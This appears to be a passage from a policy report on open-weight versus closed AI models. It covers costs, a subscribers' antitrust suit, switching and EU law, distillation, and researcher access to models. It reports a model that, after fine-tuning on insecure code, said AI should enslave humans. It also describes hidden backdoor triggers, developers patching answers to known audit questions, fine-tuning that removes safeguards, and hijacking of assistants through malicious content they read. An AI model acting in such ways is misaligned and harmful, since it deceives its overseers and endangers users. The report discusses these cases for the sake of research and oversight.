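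A model with cheaper tokens can still be worse value if it needs more of them to finish a job. In AISI's simulated network attack, using GLM-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5 or 4.6 saved less than half the cost of a run, much less than the list prices would suggest. Lower prices also encourage people to use more tokens. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion while the average price fell by four-fifths, so its customers' combined weekly bill rose from roughly $385,000 to $23 million. Most of that growth probably came from new customers and new uses, but a company that budgets for cheaper tokens could still face a larger bill.

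Small differences in quality can outweigh a lower price. Using GLM-5 instead of Opus 4.6 saves the hospital about $7 per hundred letters. But if a doctor's time costs $120 an hour and a faulty letter takes five minutes to correct, one extra faulty letter per hundred costs $10, more than the saving. The calculation is different for work that nobody checks by hand, such as sorting millions of customer messages. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate AI work does not need the smartest model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using frontier models for everyday tasks to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and one investor expected open models to handle 95% of companies' requests eventually. The investor may profit from that outcome, but the growth in open models' share of tokens is consistent with the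 forecast.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paid US subscribers to those services (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, mostly on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly backed a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs trace the start of the alleged agreement to the July statement by AI company employees, which acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

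The plaintiffs claim that subscribers would pay the same monthly fee for a weaker model than competition would have produced, which is in effect a price rise. They object to an agreement among rivals to slow down, which they say would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself for safety.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and four public statements on one day may not be enough. They will also have to show that progress slowed, or would slow, and what the difference was worth to a subscriber. Pending bills would exempt some safety agreements from antitrust law, which could protect similar arrangements in future.

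Open-weight models could limit the harm. The best of them trails the closed models by about three months, so if the four companies stopped improving their models for longer than that, a subscriber might find an equally good open model from a developer that had not joined them. That would happen only if open developers kept improving at the same pace, and any that rely on distillation would have less to copy.

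## Whether open weights deliver interoperability

A cheaper model is of little use to a customer that cannot switch to it. Switching depends on interoperability, the ability to combine or exchange models, data and tools from different suppliers. The term covers four things: moving a customised model, replacing a supplier, connecting models to tools, and getting an assistant onto a phone. Open weights help a great deal with the first, somewhat with the second, and little with the last two.

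| Kind of interoperability | What open weights provide | What they leave unsolved | How to get it without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one model with another | Several hosts can sell the same model, so a customer can change supplier and keep the model | Moving to a different model still takes new prompts and new tests | A common format for requests, or a routing service such as OpenRouter |
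| Moving data and customised models | The customer can copy a fine-tuned model to another host or its own servers | Fine-tuning done on one model does not carry over to another | Suppliers can export data, but closed suppliers keep the tuned weights |
| Connecting models to tools | Almost nothing | Whether a model uses a tool well | A shared protocol, which open and closed models can both use |
| Reaching phones and platforms | A model that can run on the phone itself | Permission to hear the user, read the screen or act in other apps | A legal duty on the platform's owner |

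### A company that has to switch

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that drafts discharge letters. It built the program on a closed model, and the model's supplier now raises the price.

Redirecting the program is the easy part, because many hosts accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced. The engineers may only have to change a web address, a password and the model's name. The program also looks up medicines in a hospital database. If it does so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, the new model can use the same connection. Anthropic, a closed developer, introduced MCP in 2024, so this kind of interoperability did not depend on anyone publishing weights.

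Getting equally good letters from the new model is the expensive part. The engineers have spent a year adjusting their prompts to the old model. A new one may write dates differently, leave out allergies, or fail to check the database when it should. The company has to rewrite its prompts, generate a thousand test letters and have doctors read them. If it had fine-tuned the old model on the supplier's servers, it would keep its training examples but lose the tuned model.

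If all this costs $60,000, a supplier can raise the bill of a company that plans a year ahead by nearly $5,000 a month without losing it as a customer. If the company had instead built on an open-weight model and bought it from a host, it could respond to a price rise by buying the same model from another host. It would still need some tests, because hosts sometimes compress a model to save memory, which can change its answers. If those tests cost $3,000, the host could add only about $250 a month.

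Moving from a closed model to an open one therefore costs as much as any other change of model, and the saving comes with later moves. A company could get some of the same protection by keeping its program working on two closed models, but it would pay for the extra prompts and tests in advance and again with every new version.

The withdrawal of a model is harder for a company to handle than a price rise because the company may have no time to test a replacement. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, customers had to move within hours. Buying the model through several cloud companies would not have helped, since the order behind the shutdown covered the model itself.

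### Anysphere's way out

Cursor's maker, Anysphere, was in a more awkward position than the letter company because it depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sold their own programming tools at low flat rates. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes an in-house model as a strategic necessity for the company.

About a quarter of the computing behind Anysphere's in-house model, Composer 2, went into the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the rest into Anysphere's further training (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026, used the same base model, but Anysphere's share of the computing rose to 85% (handyai, *Model Drop*, 2026). Anysphere trained the model inside its own software for editing files and running commands, so the model and the tools fit each other (*Cursor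 Fits Its Model to Its Agent*). Anysphere also sets the price, which for the standard version was $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

Anysphere holds the files for Composer and can keep selling it whatever Moonshot, Anthropic or OpenAI decides. A customer of a closed model cannot do this, because the supplier keeps even the versions the customer has fine-tuned and can withdraw them.

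Few companies could do what Anysphere did, though. It had the money and staff for a large training run, and a continuing supply of programming work to train on. The letter company would more likely fine-tune a small open model on a few thousand approved letters, which is much cheaper but changes the model much less.

### What still ties a customer to an open model

Licences are one constraint on interoperability. Kimi K2.5's licence requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Anysphere did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed the connection only after outsiders found traces of it. In the company's forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a customer quoted the licence and asked why the launch had left the name out. Anysphere licensed Kimi commercially through Fireworks,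 which hosts models, and it is unclear from the public record whether the display condition applied.

Displaying a name costs almost nothing, but the separate agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires larger hosts to sign may cost much more. Customers who already had K2.5 could keep using it on the old terms, but anyone who wanted K3, the better model, had to accept the new ones.

The more a company invests in customising one open model, the more it loses by switching to another. Anysphere, for example, is now training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware. It can reuse its training tasks, tests and software, but not the changes it made to Kimi's weights, because those work only with the rest of Kimi. No supplier can exploit such a loss by raising prices, so it is less dangerous than lock-in to a closed model.

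The largest models also need scarce hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and each Nvidia GB300 processor has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so a customer needs at least six of them just to load the model. The letter company would almost certainly use a host instead. It could then change hosts only if another had spare capacity, which could run out quickly if a withdrawal sent thousands of customers looking for an open model on the same day. A smaller model that runs on one or two processors is a safer fallback, if its letters are good enough.

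### The European right to leave a supplier

The European Union's Data Act gives cloud customers the right to switch to another provider or to their own machines. The contract may not require more than two months' notice. The old provider then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and must keep the service running meanwhile. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch.

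The Data Act does not mention AI models, but the Maltese lawyer Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that it probably covers companies that sell model access by the token, because their customers are in substance buying computing power. Ordinary chatbots probably fall outside it. The European Commission makes the same distinction for music streaming, where customers pay for songs, not for the computers that deliver them. Gauci's reading is plausible but untested. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* notes that the Act's definition of covered services remains contested and that the pending amendments would not clarify it.

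If Gauci is right, the letter company could take away its records but not the model. The Act's preamble, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* includes beside the articles, counts a customer's inputs and outputs as exportable data. But the Act does not oblige a provider to hand over anything protected by intellectual property or trade secrets, and Gauci finds nothing in it that would entitle a customer to model weights. A customer of a closed model can therefore exercise its right to move to its own machines and have no model to run there. An open-weight model fills that gap, so the legal right and the published weights are more useful together than either is alone.

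The Act governs how a customer leaves, so it would not have stopped the price rise or the withdrawal. A customer on a fixed-term contract may still have to pay to leave. The amendments under negotiation would expressly allow proportionate penalties for early termination, although the ban on switching charges would stay.

The United States has no general equivalent. Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act on 11 June 2026. It would bar the largest platforms from favouring their own products or stopping customers from moving their data. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AICOA Reintroduced With AI Development Carve-Out* reports a threshold of $175 billion in yearly revenue, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reaches, so the bill would do little for the letter company. The bill may also prevent regulators from dictating how companies design AI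 models, but the article relies on press coverage, not the bill's text. Like the other pending bills, the bill lapses on 3 January.

### Getting an assistant onto a phone

A developer with an excellent open-weight model still cannot offer an assistant that wakes at a spoken name, reads a calendar and sends a reply unless the phone's operating system allows this. On Android, Google has kept most of these abilities for Gemini, its own assistant. About 60% of European mobile users have Android phones.

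The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms ("gatekeepers") to give rivals the same access their own services have. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission applied this to assistants, requiring Google to open 11 Android features free of charge, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. These cover waking the assistant, seeing what is on the screen or in other apps, acting in those apps, and using the phone's processor and memory. Most must be ready by 1 August 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

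Open weights matter most for one of the 11, which will let rival developers install their own models on the phone and run them on the same terms as Google's. A small company could then fine-tune a small open-weight model and offer an assistant that never sends a message to a server. Google must also give rivals equal use of the models already on the phone, including its own Gemini Nano, so a developer can use a working model even if nobody publishes its weights.

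Platforms other than operating systems can shut out assistants too. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating Meta's limits on rival chatbots in WhatsApp, and that the British competition authority has proposed adding AI assistants to the screens where Android and Chrome users choose a search engine.

A duty to share can also lead a company to withhold a product. Apple has not launched its new assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. The Commission said Apple had asked for an exemption instead of looking for a way to comply, according to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026). The German report *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* found the block still in place in test versions of iOS 27.3, although European Mac users have had the assistant since September. ICLE's *EU’s Android AI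 Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026) predicts the same effect on Android. Apple's decision gives that prediction some support, but one company made it in a dispute with its regulator and could reverse it.

### The security objection to mandated access

An assistant that can rearrange a meeting can also read private email and send messages in the user's name. In its May response to the Commission's draft, Apple (2026) made the fullest case against opening such powers to rivals. It warns that outsiders could hijack a rival assistant through the material it reads, as CAISI's testers did with AI agents. Encryption does not help, because the assistant reads messages after the phone has decrypted them. Apple also doubts that people can judge permissions that interact when they are shown on a series of consent screens. It argues that only the operating system has enough information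 to enforce limits on every app.

Apple suggests putting a trusted agent inside the operating system. A rival assistant would ask this agent to move a meeting, and the agent would do it without handing over the calendar. Google makes a narrower objection in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, warning that the decision would remove the vetting that phone makers already do before giving assistants deep access.

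The Commission addressed part of the objection in its final version. For five of the 11 features, including control of other apps and central access to their data, Google may require assistants to pass a security certification. Either Google or an independent body can certify them, and each application must get an answer within four weeks. Google's own services must meet the same conditions. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that certification puts Google back in charge of its competitors. Google will write the terms, approve the independent certifiers and be able to suspend an assistant. Some criteria, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", are also hard for a regulator to check.

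The remaining six features, including the live feeds from the microphone, camera and screen, need no certification. In *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, Bologa (2026) sees a gap here, since a user may understand why an assistant wants to listen but be unable to tell whether it keeps the recording safe. Bologa does not conclude that phones should stay closed, because a rival might collect less data than Google does and a platform owner profits from describing openness as dangerous. Bologa instead proposes testing each assistant, including Gemini, with a malicious calendar invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service and a permission that the user has withdrawn.

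That is a better answer than Apple's trusted agent, which would protect the calendar but let Apple decide which tasks a rival could perform. But the value of that answer depends on tests that nobody has written yet. Google's draft terms are due on 1 February 2027. Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September, but its request for a temporary suspension reportedly concerns a separate order to share search data, so the Android deadlines stand for now.

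### Learning from a rival's outputs

Distillation also raises the question of whether a company may use one supplier's model to build a replacement for it. The letter company could cut its $60,000 switching cost by taking 5,000 letters that the closed model has drafted, pairing each with the doctors' notes behind it, and training a small open-weight model to produce the same letters from the same notes. The small model would learn to imitate the closed model without the company ever seeing the closed model's weights.

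A developer that wants a general model does the same on a larger scale. It sends the stronger model millions of requests in programming, mathematics and tool use, collects the answers and trains on them. This takes far less computing than discovering good answers by trial and error. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei said that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the leading American models but cannot put them ahead. If the stronger model has open weights, the developer can see the probability it gave to every possible next token, not just the token it produced, so the new model can learn more from each request.

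The terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to train competing models on the companies' model outputs. These terms clearly let a supplier close an account, but it is much less clear what else they achieve. American copyright protects only work with a human author, so a supplier may have no property right in its model's answers.

Early in 2026 all three companies disclosed what Just Security calls a pattern of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese laboratories. Anthropic gave the most detailed figures in February, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The White House's accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3 followed in July.

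Only the accusers have seen the account records, so outsiders cannot check the figures. It is even harder to establish how much the copying helped. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, and that distillation was part of the reason. But Chinese developers also improved their own methods over the same period, and officials accuse some of using smuggled chips, so nobody can say how much of the lost lead is due to distillation.

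The signatories of the open letter that Microsoft published defend distillation as a common way to improve and check models, and as part of a long tradition of building on earlier technology. They object only to "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address. Amodei endorsed that last phrase. The agreement is more limited than it looks, because the signatories do not say whether breaking a supplier's terms is unlawful. OpenAI and Google signed the letter and kept their terms.

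### Separating ordinary use from copying

The number of requests is a poor test. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, and a hospital that drafts 5,000 letters a month reaches that number in about four days. DeepSeek's alleged total of 150,000 exchanges equals only 30 months of that hospital's letters.

A ban on the technique would go too far, because it would stop the letter company from training on its own records. Suppliers' current terms forbid only the training of competing models, but this lets a supplier decide which of its customers may become rivals. Anysphere was a customer of Anthropic and OpenAI and now sells a model that competes with theirs. In Europe, the Data Act may entitle the letter company to take its outputs away, but the supplier's contract limits what it can train on them.

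Deception is the most promising test. Ordinary customers don't need thousands of accounts in false names or hidden routes around a regional block, so a rule against these would not affect them, whatever they did with the answers. Proving deception takes evidence that no single company holds. *Just Security*, drawing on work by CNAS, lists account details, network origins, patterns of use and scrambled copies of prompts as evidence companies could compare. The Schiff–Banks bill, S. 5105, would protect companies from antitrust claims over sharing this evidence.

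Targeting deception would not catch all copying. A laboratory could buy answers from a company that had obtained them openly, or collect the many that users post online. *Just Security* therefore also considers giving only trusted partners access to the strongest new models at first, which would delay every kind of copying. But a laboratory needs only one good model to copy, so the delay would work only if every developer of a comparable model took part. Paying customers such as Anysphere and the letter company would also have to wait.

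## What researchers can do with weights that they cannot do without them

A supplier that decides who may use its newest model also decides who may study it. Researchers outside the AI companies have found many of the known ways around models' safeguards, and they did much of that work on open-weight models, which they can test without permission. Closed developers reply that they give selected researchers special access. How the two compare depends on what each kind of access lets a researcher find out.

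Suppose a university team notices that a model writes worse discharge letters for elderly patients than for younger ones. The team can measure the gap with ordinary queries. Some suppliers also show the probability the model gave each alternative word, or sell fine-tuning, which would let the team test whether more examples close the gap. Under structured access, researchers get supervised use of a closed model beyond what ordinary users get, but not the weights. This might let the team query a version without filters and learn whether the filters cause the fault. With the weights, the team can look for the cause in the model's calculations. It would still need the training data to check whether the developer included too few records of elderly patients.

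| Access | What it adds | Research that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Measuring the product that people use | Testing whether an image service copies artists' work |
| Extra outputs or fine-tuning | Seeing near misses, and changing the model within the supplier's limits | Testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning |
| Structured access | Testing unreleased models or versions without safeguards | Checking a closed model for dangerous skills before launch |
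| Weights | Reading and changing internal activity, on a copy that stays the same | Finding what inside the model causes a behaviour, or repeating a test after the supplier withdraws the model |
| Weights with data and code | Rebuilding the model with one thing changed | Tracing a behaviour to the training data |

Researchers have done useful work both with and without access to weights. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists three studies from 2023 in which researchers removed models' safeguards through the suppliers' own fine-tuning services. Those studies did not need the weights, but outsiders can rerun them to check the results only while the suppliers keep the models available. OpenAI, for example, scheduled GPT-4.1 nano, one of its tunable models, for shutdown in October 2026.

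### Experiments that needed an open model

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and received insecure code without being told it was insecure. The tuned model gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

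Outsiders could produce the effect in GPT-4o but could not look inside the model for the cause. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues therefore used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, for *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned it on harmful data until it gave harmful answers on other subjects too. They then recorded its internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers, and averaged it separately for harmful and harmless answers. Subtracting one average from the other gave a single pattern. When they removed this pattern from the model's calculations, the harmful answers largely disappeared. Removing the same pattern also reduced harmful answers in versions trained on other kinds of harmful data.

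A developer could watch for such a pattern during training and catch the problem before release. The result comes from one small family of models, so it may not hold for the largest ones. OpenAI's researchers reported related patterns inside GPT-4o in June 2025, but nobody outside the company can repeat that work on the same model.

Two 2025 experiments described earlier also depended on this kind of access. CrowdStrike ran R1's raw weights, so it could rule out the filters on DeepSeek's service as the cause of the model's insecure code. O'Brien and colleagues traced knowledge of biological threats to the training text by building their own models, since nobody can remove documents from the training data of a finished one.

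### Why auditors want more than queries

Lawmakers increasingly rely on outside audits, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries alone leave too much hidden from auditors. A model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and could easily miss a hidden trigger like the one in Anthropic's 2024 experiment. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

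An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for failures more efficiently than by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether it has dangerous skills that its refusals normally hide. Neither method is guaranteed to find a hidden trigger. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, internal test results and other records of how the developer built the model, which published weights do not include.

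*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for auditing with queries, which show how the system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats queries as the minimum for a useful audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. The two positions are compatible. An auditor who wants to know whether a hospital's letter service is safe today should test it as the hospital uses it, filters included, but needs deeper access to find out what the model could do if someone removed the filters.

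Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run any test on a model's internals through a controlled connection or in a secure room, without being able to copy the files. They do not conclude that developers must publish their weights. Developers had made little use of such controlled access by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The deepest access that OpenAI, Google and Meta reported giving outside testers was the ability to query a version of the model with fewer safeguards. None of the nine reported hiring independent experts to check its own dangerous-capability tests.

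### The legal risk of testing a closed model

A researcher who tests a closed model's safeguards has to break the supplier's terms. Longpre and colleagues found that the leading companies' terms prohibited most tests of sensitive flaws and let the companies close accounts without explanation. They reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. They found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

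In one case, an artist showed that the image service Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or refund. The company also wrote in its terms that if customers knowingly infringed copyright at its expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money". Longpre and colleagues report that researchers responded to such risks by choosing safer topics, delaying their work or sharing results only with friends. They admit that their evidence leaves out anyone the risks deterred entirely.

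Two American laws add to the danger. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and the company could argue that breaking its terms ends that authorisation. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

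In 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused researchers' request for an exemption from Section 1201 to study bias and other harmful outputs. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Copyright Office thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from copyright law. The decision still helped researchers because the office also stated that using prompts to get around a model's safeguards does not by itself violate Section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

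Protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is weaker. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy creates no legal right and does not stop a company from suing. It may also exclude researchers who study bias instead of security. An existing exemption from Section 1201 covers security research, and the Copyright Office said in October 2026 that it plans to renew it until 2030 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption gives no defence under other laws.

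People who test an open-weight model on their own machines avoid most of these problems, because they have no account to lose and use nobody else's computer. They still have to follow the licence. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, ended a user's rights if the user brought an intellectual property claim based on the model's outputs.

### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to offer researchers two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish conduct that meets stated conditions. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith, would treat their work as authorised, and would waive any terms that forbid it. Under the technical one, the company would try not to penalise their accounts, offer an appeal, and restore any account it closed by mistake.

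In return, researchers would leave other people's data alone, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company could not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. The companies' promises could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so researchers who test whether a model makes illegal images would need help from the government.

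A company may struggle to tell a researcher from a criminal posing as one, since both send the same requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse through their accounts. That spreads the work of checking, but it helps researchers at institutions more than independent ones. Letting researchers appeal a suspension is fairer to independents, although they remain locked out while they wait.

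OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing legal promise to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, published a standard promise that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it commits not to sue good-faith AI researchers and to support them if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

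CyberScoop contrasts this with the tighter control that OpenAI and Anthropic keep. OpenAI selects its outside testers and assigns their work, and some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. Some delay is reasonable because a company needs time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it, but it becomes a problem when the company can postpone publication indefinitely.

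State laws on the most capable models do not fill the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published in August 2026 by disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, found no safe harbour in any of the ten bills it reviewed. Four of them are now law, in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. The review warns that these laws could make closed models harder to use for research, because a developer that must reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. This is a prediction, and Hugging Face's staff found in July that suppliers were already blocking such requests. Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes tests that a system's owner has approved.

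### Laws that would widen access

Several measures would help researchers without making any developer publish its weights.

| Measure | What researchers would get | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385 and S. 4441) | Shared computing power, data and software, and structured access to AI | House committee approved it in June; lapses 3 January 2027 |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | Common definitions and a national database for reporting flaws | House committee approved it in June; lapses 3 January 2027 |
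| EU code of practice | Deep access for evaluators of models that pose systemic risk | In use since August 2025; voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audits with access to unredacted documents | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| California's CalCompute | A plan for a public computing cluster | Part of SB 53; depends on state funding |
| New York's Empire AI | Shared computing for member universities | Running |

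The CREATE AI Act would make permanent the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot for about two years. The pilot offers datasets, cloud computing, software and places to test AI systems, according to MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June (LegiScan, *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill has not yet become law, although FedScoop reports that both parties and much of the industry back it.

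The flaw-reporting bill is more modest. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology bring companies, academics and civil society groups together to agree on what counts as a flaw and how to report it. The definition is broad, covering any behaviour that breaks a safety or security policy, even if nobody intended or suffered harm. A shared database would help researchers learn whether a fault in one model also appears in others. But reporting would be voluntary, and the bill would neither give researchers access to models nor protect them from lawsuits. Researchers who feared losing their accounts for finding flaws would also fear reporting them.

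The EU code of practice has the strongest terms on access. As the Future of Life Institute summarises them, a developer that signs must let qualified independent evaluators test its systemic-risk models. Suitable access can include internal activity, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with enough time and computing power to use them. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission. However, it can skip outside evaluation if it has shown the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code also covers researchers who test a model after release, and it bars signatories from retaliating against those who follow its conditions. It is the closest existing equivalent to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, though it binds only companies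 that sign.

An Illinois auditor, unlike a researcher, will check whether large developers have followed the state's rules. These developers must hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The report could reveal that a company ignores its own safety plan, but it will not show why a model behaves as it does.

### Whether supervised access can replace weights

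Structured access could in principle let researchers do almost everything they can do with weights, except keep a copy. But the developer decides whom to admit, what they may publish, and how long the access lasts.

Anthropic reserves its deeper access for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and OpenAI for trusted assessors. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers' strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. The companies have good reasons to be selective, since a model without safeguards could do harm and a careless tester could leak it. But the university team studying discharge letters would probably not qualify, because it is not studying weapons or loss of control.

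According to the Future of Life Institute's survey, the companies keep a lot of control over how outside test results are published. Testers who examine an OpenAI model before release need the company's approval to publish their findings, although they can publish freely if they repeat the tests on the released model. Google writes its own summary of outside findings and has the final say. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after a review in which it may remove material. OpenAI and Anthropic also require confidentiality from people who join their paid programmes for finding ways round biological safeguards. Secrecy is easier to justify for an attack's method than for its success rate.

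OpenAI and Google also gave outside testers at most three weeks of continuous access to a model before release. That may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but not for the kind of open-ended work Soligo and colleagues did on Qwen.

Developers can also withdraw access altogether. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* listed OpenAI's public fine-tuning service as an example of deep access for safety researchers. By mid-2026 OpenAI had closed the service to new users, and existing users could continue only until OpenAI retired the models they were tuning. A new team could no longer use it to repeat Betley's experiment on GPT-4o. Google and Amazon still sold fine-tuning of some closed models, but the only Claude model available for fine-tuning was Claude 3 Haiku, which was old and small.

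Lawmakers could improve all three decisions by having an independent body choose the researchers, setting a fixed limit on how long a company may delay publication, and requiring developers to keep retired models available for research. Even so, the developer would know what its critics were studying and could see their requests unless it agreed not to look.

Published weights cannot replace structured access either. Nobody can learn how safe Claude or ChatGPT is by studying Kimi, and most people use closed products. Researchers also need access to models before their release. Even if a law protected open weights, there would therefore still be a need for a safe harbour and for outside testing of closed models.

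### Models too large for a university

Critics of open release can argue that the research benefit is smaller than it looks, because the most capable open models are too large for most universities to run. Renting a server big enough to run Kimi K3, with eight processors at $3 an hour each, would cost about $4,000 a week, while OpenAI and Anthropic's research programmes typically offer credits worth up to about $1,000. Fully fine-tuning K3 would take several times as much memory as running it.

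A university could pay a host by the token to use K3, but most hosts return only the model's answers. Its researchers would then be limited to ordinary queries, although they could switch to another host if one withdrew the model.

Many useful experiments do not need the largest model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that the effects of harmful fine-tuning could spread to unrelated subjects even in a model with half a billion parameters, which runs on a laptop. Small models are good for finding mechanisms but poorly suited to measuring dangerous skills that only large models have. Researchers also have to test whether a finding holds at full size, and without large open models only closed developers could do so.

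Universities can also share the cost. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University and funded by the National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers read and change the models' internal activity remotely. This resembles the controlled connection that Casper and colleagues want for closed models, but it doesn't need a developer's agreement because anyone may host the weights. The CREATE AI Act could fund more of this. Without such funding, the right to download a model the size of K3 would mainly help companies and the few universities with large computing clusters.

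## Whether restrictions could be enforced and would be lawful

Nobody can recall published weights, so the effect of a restriction depends on when it applies. Before release, a rule has to bind only the one company that holds the weights. After release, a government has to act through the people and businesses that store, sell or use the copies.

| Where a rule applies | Before the weights are public | After copies have spread |
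|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can stop or delay the release, or force changes to the model | Can stop new versions and the developer's own paid service |
| Download site | Can require proof of testing before an upload | Can remove the main copy, but not copies elsewhere |
| Cloud host | Can block early hosting deals | Can end most commercial use of the largest models in that country |
| Business user | Can bar planned purchases | Can stop companies that obey the law |
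| Individual | Nothing to stop | Can punish harmful acts, but can hardly stop private use |

Governments can easily act against download sites, but users can easily switch to others. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and about a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept circulating. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* predicts that an order to withdraw a published model in China would have no practical effect either.

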